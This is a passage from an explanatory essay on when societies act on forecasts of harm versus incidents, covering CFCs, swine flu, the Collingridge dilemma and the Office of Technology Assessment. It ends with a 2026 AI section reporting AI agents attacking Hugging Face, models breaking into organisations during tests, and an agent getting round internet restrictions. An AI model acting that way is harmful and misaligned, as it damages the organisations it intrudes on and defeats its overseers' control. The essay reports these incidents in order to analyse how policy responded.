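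Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticised an earlier version of the count for labelling risks as real when nobody had demonstrated any harm, for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as measurements. The Scientific Alliance, a British group critical of environmental regulation, complained in an article published by Cambridge Network that the count listed the safety of the MMR vaccine as undecided. In their text, Hansen and Tickner actually describe the MMR scare as an alarm on which no regulator acted, and report that large studies found no link with autism. But leaving such scares out of the count hides the harm they cause. In this case, some British parents stopped vaccinating their children.

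The sociologist Allan Mazur used a fairer sample. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book, he took 31 public warnings from 1948 to 1971 that another researcher had collected by 1977, before the outcomes of many were known. Eighteen proved valid. If new warnings are equally reliable, a precaution that completely prevents the harm is worth taking, on average, when it costs less than 58% of that harm. Mazur also found that warnings were more often right when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than from a campaign group or a government official, and that the amount of press coverage made no difference.

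Acting on a warning that turns out to be false can also be reasonable. The swine flu programme had a budget of $135 million, and the flu pandemic of 1968 had cost the United States $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented a loss of that size, a 3.5% chance of a pandemic would have justified the spending. Some people died as a result of the vaccinations, and officials' mistake was probably to start them too soon. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic, but his committee never properly discussed this.

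Officials had relied partly on history. Flu epidemics in 1946, 1957 and 1968 suggested an 11-year cycle, but like the thirty-year cycle of bridge failures, it rested on very few cases. Unlike the warnings about lead, the flu warning brought action within months. The government was paying for the vaccine, so it didn't have to force an industry to give up a profitable product.

### The ozone layer

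Midgley also invented chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, which manufacturers later used in refrigerators and spray cans. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in *Nature* that these gases would damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they drift upwards until strong ultraviolet light splits them and releases chlorine. The chlorine then destroys ozone in two steps:

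Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is free again after the second step, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps. Nobody had yet measured any ozone loss that they could attribute to CFCs, so the forecast was the main reason for these bans. The bans were also easier to adopt because manufacturers could switch cheaply to other propellants or to pumps.

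Progress then stalled. Refrigerators, foams and electronics factories used more and more CFCs, and substitutes for these uses were harder to find. The forecast also became less alarming. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that ozone would eventually fall by about 16%, but by 1984 it had lowered its estimate to 2% to 4%. In March 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna that committed them to research and cooperation but did not require cuts in CFCs.

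Two months later, British scientists reported that the ozone above their Antarctic station had thinned by about a third each spring. Molina and Rowland had predicted only a gradual loss around the world, because their calculation left out the reactions on the surfaces of ice clouds that caused the Antarctic hole.

In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later argued that the Antarctic ozone hole had little influence on the talks because scientists had not yet proved that CFCs caused it. His account probably understates the hole's effect, since the negotiators must have known that the public was worried.

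The ozone hole clearly influenced decisions after the treaty. After scientists linked it to chlorine and found that ozone had thinned elsewhere too, DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, promised in 1988 to stop making them. In 1990 governments strengthened the treaty so that industrial countries would end production by 2000.

DuPont had already changed its position in 1986, when it supported international limits and resumed developing substitutes. A treaty would also bind its foreign competitors, and DuPont could hope to sell the replacements. In the 1920s, DuPont had helped set up the business that sold the lead additive, when the alternative was less profitable.

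The forecast was enough to get CFCs out of spray cans, but deeper cuts came only after the damage was visible and the largest producer had a substitute to sell. The forecast still saved time, because the scientists who found the ozone hole already suspected CFCs. Otherwise, they might have spent years looking for a cause while factories released more of a gas that lasts for decades.

### Acting before the harm is clear

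In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that people can easily change a technology when it is new but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they find out, factories and jobs depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. This is now known as the Collingridge dilemma.

Suppose a company uses a new material that has a 10% chance of eventually causing £20 million of damage, and replacing it now would cost £1 million. Replacing it now saves £2 million of expected damage, for a net gain of £1 million. If the company waits until it knows whether the material is harmful, and replacement then costs £16 million, the expected gain is only 10% of £4 million, or £400,000. But if replacement would still cost £1 million later, the expected gain from waiting is 10% of £19 million, or £1.9 million, so waiting is the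 better choice, provided that the material does no damage in the meantime.

Collingridge therefore advised people to choose technologies they could still change later, rather than rely on better forecasts. Popper's advice to change society one step at a time has a similar purpose. Such advice would have helped with CFCs, whose effects nobody suspected for more than 40 years. It doesn't fully address what went wrong with lead, because experts warned about lead in 1922, when it would still have been easy to replace.

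In 1972 the US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment to get better information early. The office produced around 750 reports for congressional committees, and its budget in later years was about $20 million a year. Its board had equal numbers of members from both parties, and its reports usually compared several policies without recommending one.

Some reports by the US Office of Technology Assessment seem to have influenced the law. In 1983 the office found very little evidence that lie detectors worked for screening employees, and in 1988 Congress stopped most private employers from using them. Other reports had less effect. A 1988 report warned that the software for President Reagan's planned missile defence system might fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a war. Congress gave the programme less money than requested but continued to fund it.

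Critics complained that the office's reports took too long, often more than a year, and some Republicans thought it leaned towards the Democrats. A new Republican majority ended its funding in 1995. The office seldom made dated forecasts, so nobody can calculate how accurate it was. It made Congress better informed but had no power to make it act.

### What companies and governments did about AI in 2026

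AI companies and governments took an unusual number of precautions in 2026. The table lists the main ones and what seems to have prompted them, based on company announcements, the texts of the laws, and reports by Reuters, Axios and the Associated Press.

| Date | Action | What came before it | Forecast or incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | California's law on the most advanced models takes effect | Warnings of catastrophes that had not happened | Mainly forecast |
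| 7 August | OpenAI pauses internal work on its Astra model that doesn't meet stricter controls | It can't rule out that Astra has critical hacking abilities, and its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July | Both |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training | The Hugging Face attack | Mainly incident |
| 31 August | Anthropic reports that it has halted external hacking tests and paused riskier training for several weeks | Its models had broken into three organisations during tests | Incident |
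| 12 September | Anthropic promises to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI says it will match this | An essay by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, about the pace of AI, after a summer of incidents | Both |
| Late September | OpenAI pauses other training and testing in which its most capable models use tools | An agent had got round internet restrictions during training | Incident |
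| Late September | OpenAI shelves the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits | Forecast based on tests |
| 29 September | Six technology companies sign a voluntary accord at the White House | The incidents, and calls from the companies' own leaders to slow down | Both |
| 2 December | An EU ban on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material begins to apply | People were already making such images | Incident |
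| 1 January 2027 | New York's law on advanced models, the RAISE Act, takes effect | Warnings of severe harm | Mainly forecast |

The last column is partly guesswork, because an action that follows an incident may have had other causes, and companies choose which reasons to give. But most of the pauses followed incidents, while forecasts seem to have had more influence on the state laws. People had described some of these dangers as early as 2016, but companies did not pause training in response.

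Anthropic, for example, once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that in February 2026 it dropped that promise for cases in which it has no significant lead over a competitor. Six months later, after its models had broken into real organisations, it paused some work anyway. That pause was much narrower than the one it had promised, so the two aren't strictly comparable. Still, an incident led to at least a short pause after competition had weakened a commitment based on a forecast.

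OpenAI announced its August pause about five weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, which was far faster than the response to asbestos. The harm was immediate, and the victim was a company that could identify it and complain publicly. AI might also cause slower harm, such as people losing skills they no longer practise, with no single event to prompt a pause.

The pauses were also short. OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August and began releasing Astra on 3 September. After the September incident, it said it would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as Henderson had wanted for leaded petrol, but OpenAI itself decides when it has met that burden.

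Independent evaluators could make such decisions easier to check, but outsiders would still depend on what companies let the evaluators publish, as they do with METR's redacted study of Anthropic.

Governments moved both toward and away from tighter control of AI. The same EU law that banned the abusive images also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, some to December 2027 and others to August 2028. In the United States, President Trump rejected new guardrails for AI in mid-September, then signed the White House accord two weeks later. Under the accord, the companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board oversight committee, but no court can enforce it. Britain's 1931 asbestos rules were legally binding, but factories could still largely ignore them because inspectors almost never prosecuted anyone.
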